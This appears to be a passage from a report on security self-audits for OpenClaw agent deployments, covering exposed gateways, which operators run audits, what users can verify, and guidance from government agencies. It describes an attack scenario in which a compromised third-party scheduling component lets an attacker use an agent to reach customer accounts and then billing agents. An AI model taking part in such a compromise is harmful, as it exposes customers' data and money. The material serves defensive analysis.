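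Figures for other kinds of software show how much the response can vary. In October, after attackers tampered with refrigerators in French supermarkets, the number of exposed refrigeration controllers of one model fell from more than 550 to about 350 within a week. In early November, over 1,000 servers running the code-hosting software GitLab were still unpatched three weeks after the fix came out, even though attackers were exploiting the flaw. Both figures come from Shadowserver's scans, which don't separate the effect of its warnings from that of news coverage.

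### Which operators run audits

The strongest argument for self-audits is that attackers mostly use ordinary weaknesses. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new. The agency's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected API. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find them in minutes. Several tools in earlier sections look for these two problems.

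This assessment supports fixing basic weaknesses, but it isn't an estimate of what audits achieve. It concerns attacks that use AI against organisations of all kinds, not just attacks on AI deployments. "Good practice" also goes well beyond running a scan and includes patching, controlling access and watching for intruders. The assessment may soon be out of date. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which followed it on 1 December or soon after, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation.

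The main objection is that the operators who most need an audit may be the least likely to run one. Outside containers, OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, although Techzine repeats SecurityScorecard's claim that it listens on all network connections. Most exposed gateways outside containers therefore probably belong to people who changed the setting. According to Enterprise Security Tech's summary of Bitsight's findings, many of these people put OpenClaw on a cloud server, open it to every network and work around the browser's security warnings, while others put a proxy in front of it and accidentally bypass its protections.

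Suppose the more careful half of 10,000 operators run audits. Before any audit, 2% of them have a dangerous setting, compared with 18% of the other half. That makes 100 dangerous deployments among operators who run audits and 900 among those who don't, so audits reach only 10% of the dangerous deployments. If the first share in the earlier chain were 10% rather than 30%, audits would prevent 15 of the 1,000 break-ins instead of 45.

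Zheng and colleagues describe three barriers for people without technical training: they may not understand the risk, may not know what would fix it, or may not be able to carry out the fix. The first stops people from running an audit, and the other two stop them from acting on the results. Clearer explanations could help with all three, but someone who has already dismissed a browser warning might still dismiss an audit finding.

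For both groups, checks that run without the operator having to start them are more promising. OpenClaw already won't start if its gateway accepts connections from other machines without a login. Hosting companies could also scan servers and warn the customers who run them, or block a port until the customer confirms that it should be open. These measures would cover far fewer problems than a full audit, but they would reach people who never run one.

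### What users can check for themselves

ClawHub shows downstream users a label for each skill and a skill card, a short document about the skill and its risks. Koc and colleagues also describe a digital signature for each reviewed skill, which was only a proposal when they wrote. A signature could help an operator confirm that the installed copy is the one ClawHub reviewed.

ClawHub's automated labels describe a package, not the deployment that uses it, so a skill labeled clean can still run on a gateway that has no login. Employees can use the labels only if they know which skills their company has installed.

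| Person | What they can usually check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee using an office agent | ClawHub's label, if the company says which skills it uses | Who else can command the agent, and what the last audit found |
| Customer talking to a shop's agent | The shop's privacy notice | The platform, its version, its skills and its settings |
| Someone whose email an agent reads | Usually nothing | That an agent is involved at all |

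Asking the operator about a deployment's security is safer for users than testing it themselves. Useful questions include when the last audit took place, whether it included a test from outside the network, which critical findings remain and which ones the operator has suppressed. Testing a system they don't own, for example by checking whether the gateway responds without a login, may be illegal without permission, and users would learn little about the agent's tools or conversations from a refused connection.

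Operators have a good reason not to publish full audit results, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. A short summary giving the date, the tool's version and the number of critical findings would be safer. But users would have to trust it, because the operator controls the machine that produces the report and could edit the file before publishing it. Even an unedited summary can mislead, because OpenClaw leaves suppressed findings out of its totals. Users could rely on a summary much more if someone independent had run the audit, or at least checked the suppressions and tested the gateway from outside.

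### What governments ask of operators

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the most detailed official advice. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and it came out on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice rules out many of the deployments in which downstream users have most to lose, such as an agent with access to customers' accounts.

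Self-audits can help with some of the agencies' other recommendations, but not all of them.

| Recommendation | How far a self-audit helps |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it needs | Finds some excessive access, but can't tell what the job requires |
| Carry out regular security assessments, including simulated attacks | Covers part of this if the operator also tests the running agent |
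| Require a person's approval for actions with serious effects | Can check some approval settings, but not whether people read what they approve |
| Keep detailed logs and monitor the agent | Can check some settings, but doesn't replace monitoring |
| Get regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges | Can't meet this, because the operator does the checking |

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company's agent sorts support requests and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another developer without properly reviewing its access, and the agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent to reach customers' accounts, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. An audit might detect the component's broad access, but it would be less likely to detect that the agent relies on old permission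 decisions, because that is a design flaw rather than a risky setting.

The agencies also warn that current evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which they say makes reliable validation nearly impossible. They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to favour reversible actions, which would have helped the gym customer more than a better scanner.

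The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends that organisations share what they learn from evaluations with others in the field and decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm. It includes no recommendation to show audit results to the people who use the agent or whose data it handles.

No known certification or law requires operators to show downstream users the results of a security audit. General security certificates, such as ISO 27001, cover how an organisation manages security within a scope it defines, so they don't show whether a particular agent passed an audit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer. It requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly and to tell people about a breach likely to put them at high risk. But it doesn't require them to publish the test results, so a customer may first learn about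 an unprotected gateway after somebody has exploited it. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, which probably covers many people who run an agent at home and let it read their friends' messages.
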